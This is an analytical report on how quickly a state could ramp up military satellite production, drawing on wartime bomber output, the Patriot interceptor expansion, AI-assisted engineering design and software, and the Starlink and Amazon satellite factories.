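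The government wanted car makers' plants for their experience of mass production. An article of the time in *Debate; Reuther Plan ‑ WPR and C.E. Wilson* reports that the plants were being converted in January and February 1942, soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The government paid almost 90 per cent of the cost of expanding and converting factories. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* describes the new capacity as virtually complete within a year of the United States entering the war. Total American arms output peaked in late 1943, according to *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, about a year after the factories were ready and about four years after war began in Europe.

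Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan shows where some of that time went. Ford built it to make the B-24, a heavy bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft. Charles Sorensen, who ran production at Ford, had visited Consolidated in California and found "a custom-made plane". In his account, reposted by Strategos, workers did the final assembly outdoors on a steel frame, which the heat distorted so much that no two planes came out alike without further adjustment. Ford therefore had to work out how to make the existing design in large numbers.

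Willow Run began making B-24 parts in September 1941 and eventually had more than seven million square feet of floor space, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. In October 1941, Ford got permission to also assemble whole bombers there. The first finished aircraft came almost a year later, and quality was uneven for some time, according to Periscope Film, an archive of historical footage.

The delays drew the attention of Harry Truman, then a senator leading a committee on waste in war production, who visited in April 1942 and again in February 1943. The Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* recounts that Ford's managers blamed design changes and that Truman was unimpressed. The managers had a point, because an assembly line depends on repeating the same job, and the Army kept changing the job. The Army eventually let factories mass-produce a few basic models, and the finished aircraft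 were then adapted in separate modification centres.

At its peak, Willow Run completed a bomber every 63 minutes on average, according to The Henry Ford. But a government that urgently needed bombers would have cared just as much about the year it waited for the first complete aircraft.

### Patriot interceptors since 2025

The United States is again trying to produce weapons faster, this time without converting its car industry. One of the most urgent programmes is the PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor for the Patriot air-defence system that destroys missiles by hitting them directly. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin signed a seven-year agreement with the Pentagon to increase annual capacity from about 600 interceptors to 2,000. Two months earlier, an executive had given a target of 750 by 2027, according to Shephard's *Lockheed’s deal to triple PAC-3 MSE production opens doors to portfolio boost*.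 The company delivered 620 in 2025, over 20 per cent more than the year before, and had raised production by more than 60 per cent in two years.

The first contract under the agreement came in April and was worth $4.76 billion, with deliveries until June 2030, according to NTD's *Lockheed Secures $4.76 Billion Deal to Expand Patriot Missile Production* (2026). On 29 July the government expanded it into a seven-year deal worth up to $58.6 billion, which the Daily Record's *MD-based Lockheed Martin lands $58.6B Patriot missile deal amid rising stockpile concerns* (2026) describes as a draft agreement covering fiscal years 2026 to 2032.

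Lockheed Martin (2026) now plans to triple capacity by the end of 2030. It expects jobs at its plant in Camden, Arkansas, where it completes the interceptors, to rise from 1,200 to about 1,850. If all those people worked on the interceptor, output per worker would have to nearly double.

Going from 620 interceptors in 2025 to 2,000 in 2030 would require production to grow by about 26 per cent a year, doubling every three years. Production had already grown at about that rate over the previous two years, so meeting the target would extend Lockheed's recent growth for another five years but not speed it up. If interceptor production grew as fast as artillery shell production did, it would reach 2,000 in a little over two years.

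The last full-year count is the 620 interceptors delivered in 2025, so it is too early to judge the new plan by results. Lockheed's sales rose 11 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 (Singsit, 2026, *Lockheed Martin lifts 2026 guidance as quarterly sales rise 11%*), but sales do not show how many interceptors left the factory. Demand is rising much faster than capacity. Shephard reports that the Pentagon wants 3,203 interceptors for the Army and Navy in fiscal 2027, up from 357 the year before. The 2027 request exceeds the factory's planned capacity for 2030.

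Missiles arrive long after they are funded. Pentagon budget documents give manufacturing lead times of 25 to 51 months for critical munitions, according to *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?*, a progress report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Suppliers must expand too. Boeing makes the PAC-3 MSE missile's seeker, the part that finds and tracks the target. It began work to triple seeker output in April 2026, when it agreed the outline of a deal, but finalised the seven-year, $14.7 billion agreement only in October, according to Simkins and Barrett (2026), in *Boeing locks in 7-year deal to triple PAC-3 MSE seeker output*.

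Some parts can move to a new supplier much more quickly. GM Defense, part of the car maker General Motors, signed a formal contract for interceptor housings on 6 August 2026 and delivered the first batch 22 days later, as Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Gets GM Defense-Made PAC-3 MSE Components* reports. Preparations may have started before the contract, and the first batch is weak evidence of the eventual production rate. Still, GM could use casting and machining skills it already had.

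A manufacturer can also simplify the product. Lockheed is developing a variant called ACE at half the price, with a simpler motor and a warhead that explodes near the target, so the interceptor does not need a direct hit. Sprenger (2026), in *Lockheed eyes fresh PAC-3 interceptor production options for Ukraine, Europe*, reports that several countries are interested in making ACE. A state short of satellites could similarly accept a less capable sensor or fewer laser terminals, if the mission allowed it.

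The Patriot case shows what large orders and long contracts can achieve by themselves, and a satellite programme would probably start under similar conditions. It is a poor guide to the fastest possible growth, because the American economy isn't mobilised for war. The United States spent 3.1 per cent of its output on defence in 2025, compared with 7.5 per cent in Russia and 39.6 per cent in Ukraine, both of which CSIS classes as wartime economies.

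### Taking capacity from other industries

American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year while the economy grew far more slowly. This was possible because the aircraft industry was small and took factories, workers and materials from the rest of the economy. Ford, for example, stopped making civilian cars between 1942 and 1945. Resources can also come from abroad. Soviet factories received thousands of American machine tools and used some of them to make tanks.

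A government that gave satellites priority could therefore begin a surge in production without waiting for an industrial explosion. If satellite makers used one thousandth of a country's manufacturing capacity, for example, they would need only another three thousandths to quadruple their output with the same methods.

The Epoch range gives a rough idea of how fast satellite production could rise. If an industry making a steady 100 satellites a year began to multiply its output by 2.2 each year, it would reach 400 a year, the number of replacements the example constellation needs, in 21 months. At 1.4 times a year, it would take just over four years. Neither figure includes the initial wait for a factory. The range also may not transfer well to satellites, because Denain and Rivière list them among their more distant comparisons for robots.

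But diversion can't continue for long. If those satellite makers doubled their capacity every eight months, they would use about an eighth of the country's manufacturing after seven doublings, in less than five years. After three more, they would need more than all of it. An industrial explosion could support growth for much longer because it would enlarge total manufacturing, so other industries would not have to shrink. This advantage matters less to a state that wants 2,000 satellites than to one that wants hundreds of thousands, or wants to expand all its armed forces at once.

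Expanding several programmes at once would be difficult even today. Lockheed Martin is trying to triple its interceptor output while it builds satellites for SDA, and L3Harris makes both rocket motors for missiles and SDA satellites. The two kinds of work need different factories, but they may compete for engineers, electronics and managers. Government priority also helps each programme less as more programmes receive it.

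Converting civilian industry to military production can also draw only on what that industry already has. In 1942, car makers had buildings and machine tools suitable for making aircraft parts. The closest equivalent for satellites today is a commercial manufacturer such as SpaceX, which builds Starlink internet satellites in large numbers. If no civilian firm makes a suitable infrared detector, the government can't get one quickly by ordering civilian firms to produce it.

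### Why satellites are a harder case

The most serious problem with the wartime comparison is that all the aircraft American air forces fought with were already in production or under development before Pearl Harbor. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, a weapon rarely took less than three years to go from first idea to use in combat, and often took five or more, despite intensive efforts to shorten that time. Major wartime advances such as jet propulsion mostly came too late to strengthen the air forces during the war. One of the largest industrial efforts in history multiplied production of known aircraft, but new ones still took years to develop.

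The growth factors in the Epoch table therefore measure production rate and provide very little information about lead time. A state could reasonably hope for growth like that of wartime fighters or modern shells if it wanted more copies of a communications satellite it already builds, but if it needed a new missile-tracking sensor, its position would be closer to that of the jet engineers. The Patriot interceptor belongs with the first group because Lockheed was already making hundreds a year, but its expansion is still due to take until 2030.

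Several products in the table are also much simpler than a satellite. A shell has few parts, and a workshop can build a small drone. The number of parts alone does not rule out a surge, since factories learned to mass-produce bombers with more than 30,000 different parts. Being able to work on bombers after they were built mattered more. Factories sometimes froze a design to keep the line moving and sent out aircraft with known flaws for mechanics to fix later. Operators can update a satellite's software in orbit, but they can't bring the satellite back to replace a faulty sensor, so they have to find such faults before launch. Copying the wartime approach could put many satellites in orbit with the same defect.

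Satellites also need much smaller production runs. At one unit every 63 minutes, a plant working around the clock would finish all 2,000 satellites of the example constellation in about three months. The plant would have taken perhaps two years to build, and would then be needed mainly for replacements. A plant making 400 a year would finish only about one a day. For a constellation of this size, a state would gain little from matching the peak rates of wartime factories, and much more from producing its first working satellite sooner.

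## What AI can speed up in design and software

A state has to finish a satellite's design and software before it can launch the first one, unless it already has a satellite worth copying. AI already does some of this work much faster than people. NASA engineers have used it to cut the time needed to design small metal parts from days to hours, and AI coding tools have greatly increased how much code programmers write. There is much weaker evidence that whole spacecraft or finished software are ready sooner as a result.

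### From requirements to released drawings

Design starts by breaking a mission down into requirements for each part. At NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, a goal such as imaging planets around other stars determines the size of the mirror and the kind of orbit, which then determine what the detector must do. In create's *How NASA uses generative design to triple component strength*, Ryan McClelland, a research engineer at Goddard, says that generative AI helps to "radically speed up" this step, but he gives no figures. Speed may matter less here than getting the requirements right. Raytheon misread what SDA wanted from its tracking satellites, a mistake that faster drawings would not have fixed. McClelland (2023), in *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, makes the same point about his own software, which produces the wrong part if an engineer enters the wrong loads.

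Engineers then compare alternatives in trade studies, such as a larger mirror against a lighter satellite. Language models could draft these comparisons and run the calculations behind them. Reim's *NASA Tests AI's Ability To Engineer A Spaceship* describes a small NASA group testing whether teams of AI agents can develop a design from a couple of sentences. In the abstract of a talk on this idea, NASA's *Text-to-Spaceship* (2026), McClelland promises to make mission development ten times faster. The abstract gives no timings, so the claim is best read as a forecast.

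The best evidence is for software that shapes structural parts. An engineer enters the loads, the attachment points, the material, the target mass and the spaces the part must keep clear. The software divides the available space into small blocks, calculates the stress on each one and removes material that carries little load. It repeats this until the part meets its targets and a machine could make it, then produces a digital model for the factory. McClelland says this is not generative AI in the sense that language models are. Most of the method predates language models, so the results are weak evidence of what newer AI could add.

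McClelland (2022), in an earlier paper also called *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing*, compared the software with two expert engineers in designing a bracket to hold a mirror assembly on a balloon-borne telescope. The bracket had to weigh about 0.2 kg and have no natural frequency below 100 hertz, so that the telescope's cooler would not shake it.

| | Engineers' third attempt | Software, for machining | Software, for 3D printing |
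|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.27 kg | 0.20 kg | 0.20 kg |
| Lowest vibration frequency | 65 Hz | 147 Hz | 177 Hz |
| Highest predicted stress | 103 MPa | 14.8 MPa | 11.2 MPa |
| Time to make | no supplier would quote | 3 days | 3 weeks |

The engineers spent two days on four attempts. The last one met the requirements, but neither a milling machine nor a printer could make it. With the software, one engineer spent about half an hour entering the requirements, and the computer then worked for about an hour.

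That cuts design time roughly tenfold, but the total time to get a part falls by less. If the engineers' bracket had been as easy to machine as the software's, it would have taken five days, two for design and three for machining, while the software's would have taken a little over three. With printing, the total would have fallen by only about a tenth.

The comparison also covers only one bracket, and McClelland, who developed the process, did the structural analysis for the human team. He reports similar savings on 20 other parts, and NASA has since used the method about 60 times. For one optical bench, the software merged about ten parts into one and cut the mass from 3.6 kg to about 0.6 kg. *Evolved Structures* (McClelland, 2024) mentions plans to use such parts on Dragonfly, a NASA mission to Saturn's moon Titan.

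McClelland claims that the process cuts development from months to days, a far larger saving than the bracket comparison shows. Most of the difference probably comes from having fewer handovers. At Goddard, a designer usually makes a model, an analyst checks it, the designer produces a drawing and a machinist evaluates it, often in separate organisations. The software checks strength and ease of manufacture while it designs the part, and the factory works directly from the digital model. Engineers can also build in written standards, such as how close a bolt may sit to an edge. But in McClelland's chart, the faster process still ends with the same steps as the old one: inspection, qualification and flight.

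SDA's contractors would gain less from this method than a team starting from scratch, because they begin with commercial buses whose structure is already designed. The method would help most with a new payload, if the payload's structure rather than its detector was causing the delay.

### Rocket engines in three weeks

LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, has automated the design of a more complicated product. Its software, Noyron, uses physics, engineering rules and the limits of 3D printers to turn a performance target into a design for a printable rocket engine. The company says two engines went from specification to ignition in less than three weeks, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*. Each was designed to produce 20 kilonewtons of thrust, about enough to lift two tonnes.

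One engine, which had an ordinary bell-shaped nozzle, ran steadily at its intended pressure and thrust, and LEAP 71 reported a combustion efficiency above 93 per cent. The other was an aerospike, in which the combustion chamber surrounds a central spike. It reached full pressure, but start-up problems limited it to one burn.

All these figures come from the company. AEL, which operates a British test site, confirms that an earlier Noyron engine made a long burn there at 5 kilonewtons, but this does not verify how quickly it was designed.

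An engine that has fired once also needs much more work before it is ready to fly. Greta, a European engine in the 5-kilonewton class, also has a printed combustion chamber. It fired and restarted many times between July and November 2025. ArianeGroup began designing a more flight-like version in February 2026 and plans to test it at the end of 2027, nearly two years later, according to ESA's *Greta rocket engine completes first test campaign*. A small budget may explain some of that time, since the first tests were part of a €3 million contract. But ESA also wants an engine that restarts reliably, which is much harder to show than a first ignition.

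LEAP 71 has since designed an aerospike with ten times the thrust. The manufacturer HBD printed it in one piece in 289 hours, or about 12 days (3D Printing Industry, *LEAP 71 and HBD produce 200 kN 3D printed aerospike rocket engine*). Aspire Space (2026), the intended customer, announced the finished engine in March and scheduled its first firing for later in the year. Before the firing, the engine had to go through acceptance checks and be installed on a test stand (3D ADEPT, 2026).

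Customers do not seem ready to skip these steps. The Exploration Company, a European spacecraft maker, has licensed Noyron for five years but will still verify and test every design as usual, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and The Exploration Company Partner to Enhance Design Rocket Engines*. Satellite thrusters are much smaller than these engines, so LEAP 71's work matters here mainly as evidence of how much sooner software can get a design to its first test.

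### What simulation cannot settle

Both NASA and LEAP 71 rely on simulation to reject bad designs before anyone makes them. NASA uses finite element analysis, which divides a part into many small pieces and calculates how each one bends and carries load. Some simulations, such as those of how a whole satellite heats and cools in orbit, can be too slow to run for every possible layout. In those cases, engineers can train a faster, approximate model on the results of a few hundred full simulations. At one second per layout, the model can screen about 86,000 layouts a day, and engineers can run the full simulation on the best few. The model will repeat any mistakes in the simulations used to train it.

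The size of those mistakes varied widely in NASA's bracket tests. The three brackets that NASA shook each had a lowest vibration frequency within 3 per cent of the prediction. But brackets generally failed at loads more than 200 per cent higher than predicted. McClelland thinks this is because the software based its predictions on the most heavily stressed point in the model, which is a cautious method. The error was on the safe side, but it means the brackets could probably have been lighter. For a sensor that has to pick out a faint missile, an error of that size in either direction could be much more serious.

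Materials also vary. The simulation predicted that the printed brackets would be stronger than the machined one, but they were weaker. McClelland took the printed metals' properties from manufacturers' data sheets, and the strength of printed metal can depend on the supplier's machine and software. More computing power won't fix this until somebody measures the metal the supplier produces. Engineers also can't simulate the printing process accurately, so they often have to reprint parts after failures.

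Some physics may be missing from the model or hard to get right. Methane is harder to model than the kerosene in LEAP 71's earlier engines because its density changes a lot with temperature and pressure. The company reported that temperatures and pressures in the new tests fell within the expected ranges, but the aerospike had trouble starting. Lin Kayser, a founder of LEAP 71, says in *LEAP 71 Successfully Tests Two Fully 3D Printed Methane Rocket Engines* that firing the engines provides data that "can only be obtained in the real world".

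Finally, a simulation needs information that another company may not have or may not share. NASA's software treats equipment mounted on a bracket as a weight with no stiffness, partly because the equipment's design is often unspecified or still changing. That assumption is conservative, so it works for a bracket. Engineers have no equally safe assumption for how another firm's software will format a message, or how its laser terminal will respond when a link fails. SDA's contractors found mismatches in such details only when they tried to connect their systems.

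### Better experiments

More capable AI could reduce the number of tests by choosing them better. Suppose a satellite keeps shutting down because one of its 16 components is faulty. Checking the components one at a time could take 15 tests. If engineers can test them in groups, they can rule out half the remaining components with each test and find the fault in four tests. LEAP 71 already chooses some of its tests for what it can learn from them. It fired an engine about once a month for 18 months, deliberately varying the designs to find the limits of Noyron's physics.

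AI could also choose designs that need less testing. Machining NASA's optical bench from a single block of aluminium avoided bolted joints between its parts. Such joints can obstruct the flow of heat, and engineers would have had to model and check them. An AI might choose a heavier metal with well-known properties over a lighter one that would need months of tests.

But better choices cannot shorten every test. If a component has to run for six months to show that it does not wear out, an AI might find a way to avoid the test or run it alongside other work, but the test itself would still take six months. Some questions also need many trials. To be 95 per cent confident that a device works at least 99 per cent of the time, engineers relying only on pass-or-fail results need 299 trials in a row without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. An AI could reduce that number only by giving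 them good reason to trust other evidence, such as a model of how the device fails.

So the disagreement is largely about how well a model based on past tests can predict a new design. An experiment could test this by giving two teams the same new component to develop, with an AI choosing the tests for one of them. Both teams would record their predictions before each test, and an outside laboratory would decide when each design passed. If the optimists are right, the team with the AI should need fewer tests and redesigns, even when the component is unlike anything in the AI's data.

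LEAP 71 could provide weaker evidence by publishing its predictions and results for every firing, including the failures. Its larger aerospike engine would be a good test because the smaller one had trouble starting. If the larger one starts cleanly the first time, the lessons from the smaller one probably carried over.

### From code to finished software

In software too, speeding up one step has not sped up the delivery of finished products by as much, even though a computer can build and test a program in minutes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. It compared programmers who adopted AI tools with similar programmers a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, to agents that carry out whole tasks alone.

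| Measure, from smallest unit to finished product | Output with AI tools, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3× |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. The commits figure includes agents that work alone, but the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents because they can't release software directly, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Without those agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent, still far more than the rise in releases.

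Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work later in the process, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, if the output of an earlier step grows by a factor *A* while human effort at the next step stays the same, the next step's output grows by

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *θ* measures how strongly the next step depends on the earlier one, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort. Their data fit a *σ* of about 0.25, so code is a poor substitute for review. If *θ* is one half, for example, doubling the code raises the next step's output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26 per cent.

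The limit disappears if AI can do every later step without human help, so the study can't rule out a much larger effect from future AI. The study is also observational, although the researchers checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before the tools arrived. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three randomised experiments with 4,867 programmers, in which an early autocomplete tool raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent. But Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which AI agents reduced experienced programmers' productivity by 19 per cent.

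Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply to other fields, and flight software differs from most projects on GitHub. An app developer can fix a flawed release the next day, but a flaw that points a satellite's antenna the wrong way may leave it unable to receive a fix. A satellite programme also needs one working version, and more releases do not mean that any one of them arrives sooner. But if each programmer worked on one release at a time, 30 per cent more releases would mean about 23 per cent less time for each.

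NASA's autoNGC, which lets a spacecraft navigate by itself, shows how long conventional flight software can take to develop. NASA's *Goddard IRAD Annual Report 2024/2025* (2025) dates the idea to about 2018 and the first flight to May 2025. The team needed four years of internal funding, other investment and a partner willing to try the software in space, even though it could reuse a navigation library with more than 25 years of flight history. An AI that wrote code instantly would have shortened only part of those seven years.

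The engineers sent autoNGC to two satellites already in orbit instead of waiting for a new launch, and its position estimates agreed closely with those made on the ground. A state in a hurry could likewise launch satellites with enough software to keep them safe and send the rest later. But a six-month wait for tracking software would use up a tenth of a satellite's five-year life.

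## Automating aerospace factories and their workforce

SpaceX already builds about ten Starlink internet satellites a day. At that rate, once the design and software are ready, it would take less than seven months to build the 2,000 satellites of the example constellation. Military satellite makers deliver far fewer, partly because they get small orders and change the design often. Robots could help them, but much of SpaceX's advantage comes from building similar satellites thousands of times.

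### From craft work to a moving line

A craft-built satellite stays in one place while specialists come to it to fit each bracket, route each cable and check the result. If a part doesn't fit, they adjust it, and an engineer records the change for that satellite alone. This makes sense for one or two expensive satellites, because special tools would cost more than they saved.

On a moving line, the satellite goes from station to station and each team repeats one job. Fixtures, which are frames that hold parts in the same position every time, replace much of the measuring and adjusting. All the stations have to keep the same pace. A factory that runs nonstop and makes 70 satellites a week must finish one every 2.4 hours, so a job that takes 12 hours needs five stations working side by side.

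Designers can make automation easier by reducing the number of parts that people have to join by hand. The total number of parts is a poor measure of the difficulty. Amazon counts roughly 4 million components in each satellite for Leo, its rival to Starlink, according to The Vanguard USA's *Amazon Leo passes 1,000 satellites built, plans 2026 service* (2026), but that presumably includes tiny electronic parts, which machines have long placed on circuit boards. Having a technician thread a single cable through a crowded satellite bus can take more work than placing thousands of those parts.

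A mistake can also affect more satellites on a production line. If each satellite spends four weeks in a factory that makes 70 a week, about 280 are under construction at any time. A bad connector found only in the final test could force workers to reopen all of them, whereas a craft team would have to repair one. A fast line therefore needs tests at early stations and engineers who can fix the cause quickly. Amazon put some of its design engineers in the factory for this reason and says it invented faster ways to test hardware.

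### How Starlink reached 70 satellites a week

SpaceX launched its first batch of internet satellites more than four years after announcing the plan, and took about another year to reach a high production rate.

| Date | Starlink production |
|---|---|
| January 2015 | SpaceX announces the plan |
| 2019 | First launch |
| Mid-2020 | 120 a month, or 1,440 a year |
| 2024 | 2,880 in the year (outside estimate) |
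| December 2025 to April 2026 | About 70 a week, or 3,640 a year |

The starting date comes from GeekWire's *SpaceX is churning out 70 Starlink satellites a week in Redmond*. SpaceX reported the 2020 rate to the US communications regulator, according to Assembly Magazine's *SpaceX is Manufacturing 100-Plus Internet Satellites per Month* (2020). The latest rate is from SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its 2026 public share offering.

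Launches support the company's figure. SpaceX launched about 3,100 Starlink satellites in 2025, or 60 a week. An observer quoted in Advanced Television's *Impressive Starlink deployment rate* (2026) counted 4,207 satellites launched in the 469 days to April 2026, about 63 a week. The research firm Quilty Space, also the source of the 2024 figure, gives a higher estimate of current production, more than 4,000 a year (Forrester, 2026, in *Analyst*), but the company's figure fits the launches better.

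SpaceX's satellite output has grown by only about 18 per cent a year since mid-2020, far more slowly than wartime aircraft production. But the satellites have also improved. In 2025 SpaceX added more than 270 terabits per second of capacity with just over 3,000 satellites, or about 90 gigabits per second each. It has designed the next version, V3, to carry 1,000 gigabits per second. SpaceX says the manufacturing cost per unit of capacity has fallen to about a third of the first version's with the current V2 Mini, and it expects V3 to reduce it to a ninth.

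SpaceX attributes much of its speed to making parts itself. Its factory in Redmond, Washington, makes structures, antennas, propulsion, solar arrays and lasers for its satellites. In Starlink's *Progress 2025*, the company says it has also brought critical machined parts and circuit-board assembly in-house, which gives its designers quicker feedback and increases the share of parts that work the first time. It now has more than 700,000 square feet in Washington state, including a new 270,000-square-foot campus. SpaceX claims in its prospectus that it can improve a design in weeks, while some older companies take years. That comparison deserves some caution because a prospectus is meant to sell shares, but the number of satellites in orbit is easy to check.

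A state could try to use this production line directly. SpaceX sells a government version of its satellites, called Starshield, which it designed to carry a range of sensors so that each programme doesn't need its own spacecraft. A communications constellation might need few changes, but a missile-tracking sensor would probably need steadier pointing and better cooling. With each change to the bus, the proven line could build less of the satellite.

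SpaceX also accepts shorter satellite lifetimes than most builders of large military satellites would. It estimates that its satellites are useful for three to five years, and it often removes them from orbit sooner. The example constellation would need 667 replacements a year instead of 400 if its satellites lasted three years instead of five. At its current rate, Redmond could still build those 667 in less than ten weeks.

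### Stated capacity and actual deliveries

Amazon's satellite factory in Kirkland, Washington, shows how quickly production can rise once the design and the building are ready. Amazon took six months to make its first 27 satellites and now makes 27 a week. It was building three or four a month before its first launch of production satellites in April 2025, so output has doubled about every three and a half months since then. GeekWire reports a lower starting rate of one a month. From either starting rate, output has grown faster than in any of the wartime surges in the Epoch study.

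But that pace can't continue in the same building. Amazon says the factory can build at most five satellites a day, or 25 in a five-day week, and 27 a week already exceeds that. To go much faster, the company would have to run the line on more days, speed up its slowest stations or build another factory.

Military deliveries are much smaller. York Space Systems, one of SDA's main suppliers, handed over its first 21 Tranche 1 satellites in August 2025 (Albon, 2025, *York delivers 21 satellites for Space Development Agency launch*). It began shipping its second lot about ten months later, in June 2026. York calls this evidence of "high-rate production capabilities" but doesn't give a rate.

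| Factory | Stated rate | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Redmond | About 70 a week | About 3,100 launched in 2025 |
| Amazon, Kirkland | Up to 5 a day | More than 1,000 built by October 2026, 396 launched |
| York, Denver | "High-rate", no number | 42 for Tranche 1, in two lots ten months apart |

SpaceX could make 42 satellites in just over four days, though York's would differ in their radios and security equipment. York was also filling a fixed order, so its deliveries don't show how fast its factory could run. It was the first Tranche 1 contractor to finish building its satellites, and it may now have too few orders. Its revenue fell by 7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and it wrote off $750 million of goodwill, citing uncertainty about the timing and size of contract awards, according to Jspace News' *York Space Systems takes $750 million goodwill charge* (2026). A company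 short of orders has little reason to buy robots for a production line that might stand idle.

Parts shortages can limit output even when a factory has spare capacity. SatNews' *Satellite Primes Quoted Factory Rates of Up to Two a Day* (2026) reports that at a meeting in Paris in September 2026, satellite makers quoted rates of up to two satellites a day, while their component suppliers described 18-month waits. Buyers should therefore assume that a stated capacity refers only to final assembly until the factory has delivered at that rate for several months.

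### What repetition saves, and what redesign costs

The labour needed per satellite falls as workers get faster with repetition and engineers improve the tools and instructions. If it follows an 85 per cent learning curve, each doubling of cumulative production cuts it by 15 per cent. Going from the 10th satellite to the 1,000th takes log₂(100), or about 6.64, doublings, so the 1,000th needs 0.85^6.64, or about 34 per cent, of the labour of the 10th.

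| Satellite number | Labour, relative to the 10th |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 42 | 71% |
| 100 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 34% |
| 2,000 | 29% |

On an 85 per cent learning curve, the last satellite in York's Tranche 1 order would take 71 per cent as much labour as the 10th. With the same staff, a factory building its 1,000th satellite could make almost three times as many a year as when it built its 10th, provided that parts and test equipment kept up. The result depends heavily on the assumed curve. The 1,000th satellite would take 50 per cent as much labour as the 10th on a 90 per cent curve and 23 per cent as much on an 80 per cent curve.

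Redesign reverses part of this gain. Suppose a company changes the parts that account for half the labour after its 1,000th satellite, and work on the new parts is as slow as it was on the 10th. The next satellite then needs about 67 per cent of the original labour, twice as much as the one before. After another 90 satellites, that falls to about 46 per cent. If a company makes the same change after 42 satellites, the labour per satellite rises from 71 to about 86 per cent of the original, and if its next order is also for 42, it has little time to recover. This is why the Pentagon's cost office expected SDA's changes from tranche to tranche to reset much of the learning.

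Some redesigns are still worth it. In January 2025 SpaceX began launching a lighter V2 Mini that removed known failure points from earlier versions. A simpler satellite may need less labour from the start than the old one needed after 1,000 units. SpaceX can also spread the cost of a change over thousands of satellites. A state that needs satellites quickly could get some of the same benefit by keeping the bus design fixed and changing only the payload or the software, although its later satellites would use an older bus.

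AI could speed up learning by, for example, detecting when one technician finds a better order for a job and teaching it to everyone else the same day. If this turned an 85 per cent learning curve into an 80 per cent one, the 1,000th satellite would need a third less labour, but the 20th only about 6 per cent less.

### What robots do in aerospace plants

Aerospace robots work best when they can repeat a precise movement on a rigid part. Computer-controlled machines have cut metal parts for decades. Other machines lay strips of carbon fibre onto a mould to form wings and fuselage sections, and robots drill many of the thousands of holes in an aircraft. Factories inspect parts for defects with cameras, laser scanners and ultrasound, often using software that marks suspicious areas for a person to judge.

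People still do most of the work on parts that are soft, hidden or unpredictable. A wiring harness, the bundle of cables that connects a satellite's equipment, bends differently each time someone picks it up. Technicians have to route it around other parts and feel whether each connector is fully plugged in. Optics specialists align lasers and telescopes through small adjustments, but gluing or screwing a part down can then shift it slightly out of place. Finding faults is even harder, because the same symptom can come from a loose connector, a software error or the test equipment.

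Even drilling can be hard to automate. Boeing spent several years trying to assemble 777 fuselages with pairs of robots, one inside and one outside, that drilled holes and installed fasteners. It had trouble keeping the robots coordinated, and in 2019 it went back to mechanics using simpler drilling machines that move along tracks. The robots had to follow programmed movements, so their failure is weaker evidence about machines that can detect and correct errors. But Boeing also had far more repetitive work to justify its investment than any military satellite maker has.

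Whether automation pays often depends on how many units a factory makes. A partly automated factory in Bastrop, Texas, makes Starlink's ground terminals, the dishes customers install at home. It went from nothing to more than 70,000 kits a week in under two years, with over 1,000 workers, according to *Watch how SpaceX makes 15,000 Starlink satellite internet kits a day (video)*. By the end of 2025, SpaceX could make more than 170,000 kits a week across the United States, about 2,400 for every satellite.

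Suppose engineers need 2,000 hours to program and test a robot that saves one hour of labour per unit. A factory making 400 satellites a year would need five years to recover those hours, by which time the design would probably have changed. A terminal factory would recover them in its first day. If AI cut programming and testing to 100 hours, the satellite factory would break even after three months. The most useful advance for military satellites may therefore be robots that learn new jobs quickly, even if they work no faster than people.

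SpaceX's engineers follow a five-step method in which automation comes last. They first question the requirements, then remove unnecessary parts and processes, improve what remains and speed it up. This order keeps them from building an expensive robot for a part they later remove. It also means a new satellite would probably start on a mostly manual line, unless AI made robots much cheaper to retrain.

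### Relativity Space's retreat from printing

Relativity Space, an American rocket company, planned to 3D-print almost an entire rocket with large robotic arms, using a hundredth of the usual number of parts, and to go from raw material to a finished rocket within 60 days. Its first rocket, Terran 1, was about 85 per cent printed by mass. It flew once, in March 2023. The printed structure survived the greatest aerodynamic stress of the flight, but the upper-stage engine malfunctioned and the rocket did not reach orbit.

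A few weeks later, Relativity retired Terran 1 and turned to a larger rocket, Terran R. It decided to make the long, straight tank sections from conventional aluminium and to use printing mainly for more complicated parts. It expected combining the two methods to get the rocket to customers sooner.

Printing had worked well enough to fly, so the retreat reflects speed and cost more than feasibility. A tank section is a simple cylinder, which a factory can roll and weld from metal sheets faster than a printer can build it in thin layers. Printing saves more on an engine, where it can replace many joined parts and narrow cooling channels. Even then, a printer that takes 12 days per engine, as HBD's did for LEAP 71's large aerospike, can make only about 30 a year, so higher output would require more printers.

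Relativity changed rockets partly to serve customers with heavier satellites, which makes the lesson less clear. Still, the company had a strong reason to defend the idea on which it had raised its money, and it chose older methods when it wanted to deliver sooner. A state planning a fast build-up should expect the quickest factory to mix methods too.

### How many workers, and which ones

Final assembly needs relatively few people. At 27 satellites a week, Amazon's Kirkland factory would build about 1,400 a year with its more than 500 engineers and technicians. At the same productivity, building 400 satellites a year would take about 140 people. If each military satellite took ten times as much labor, the same output would take about 1,400 people, which a large country could find without robots.

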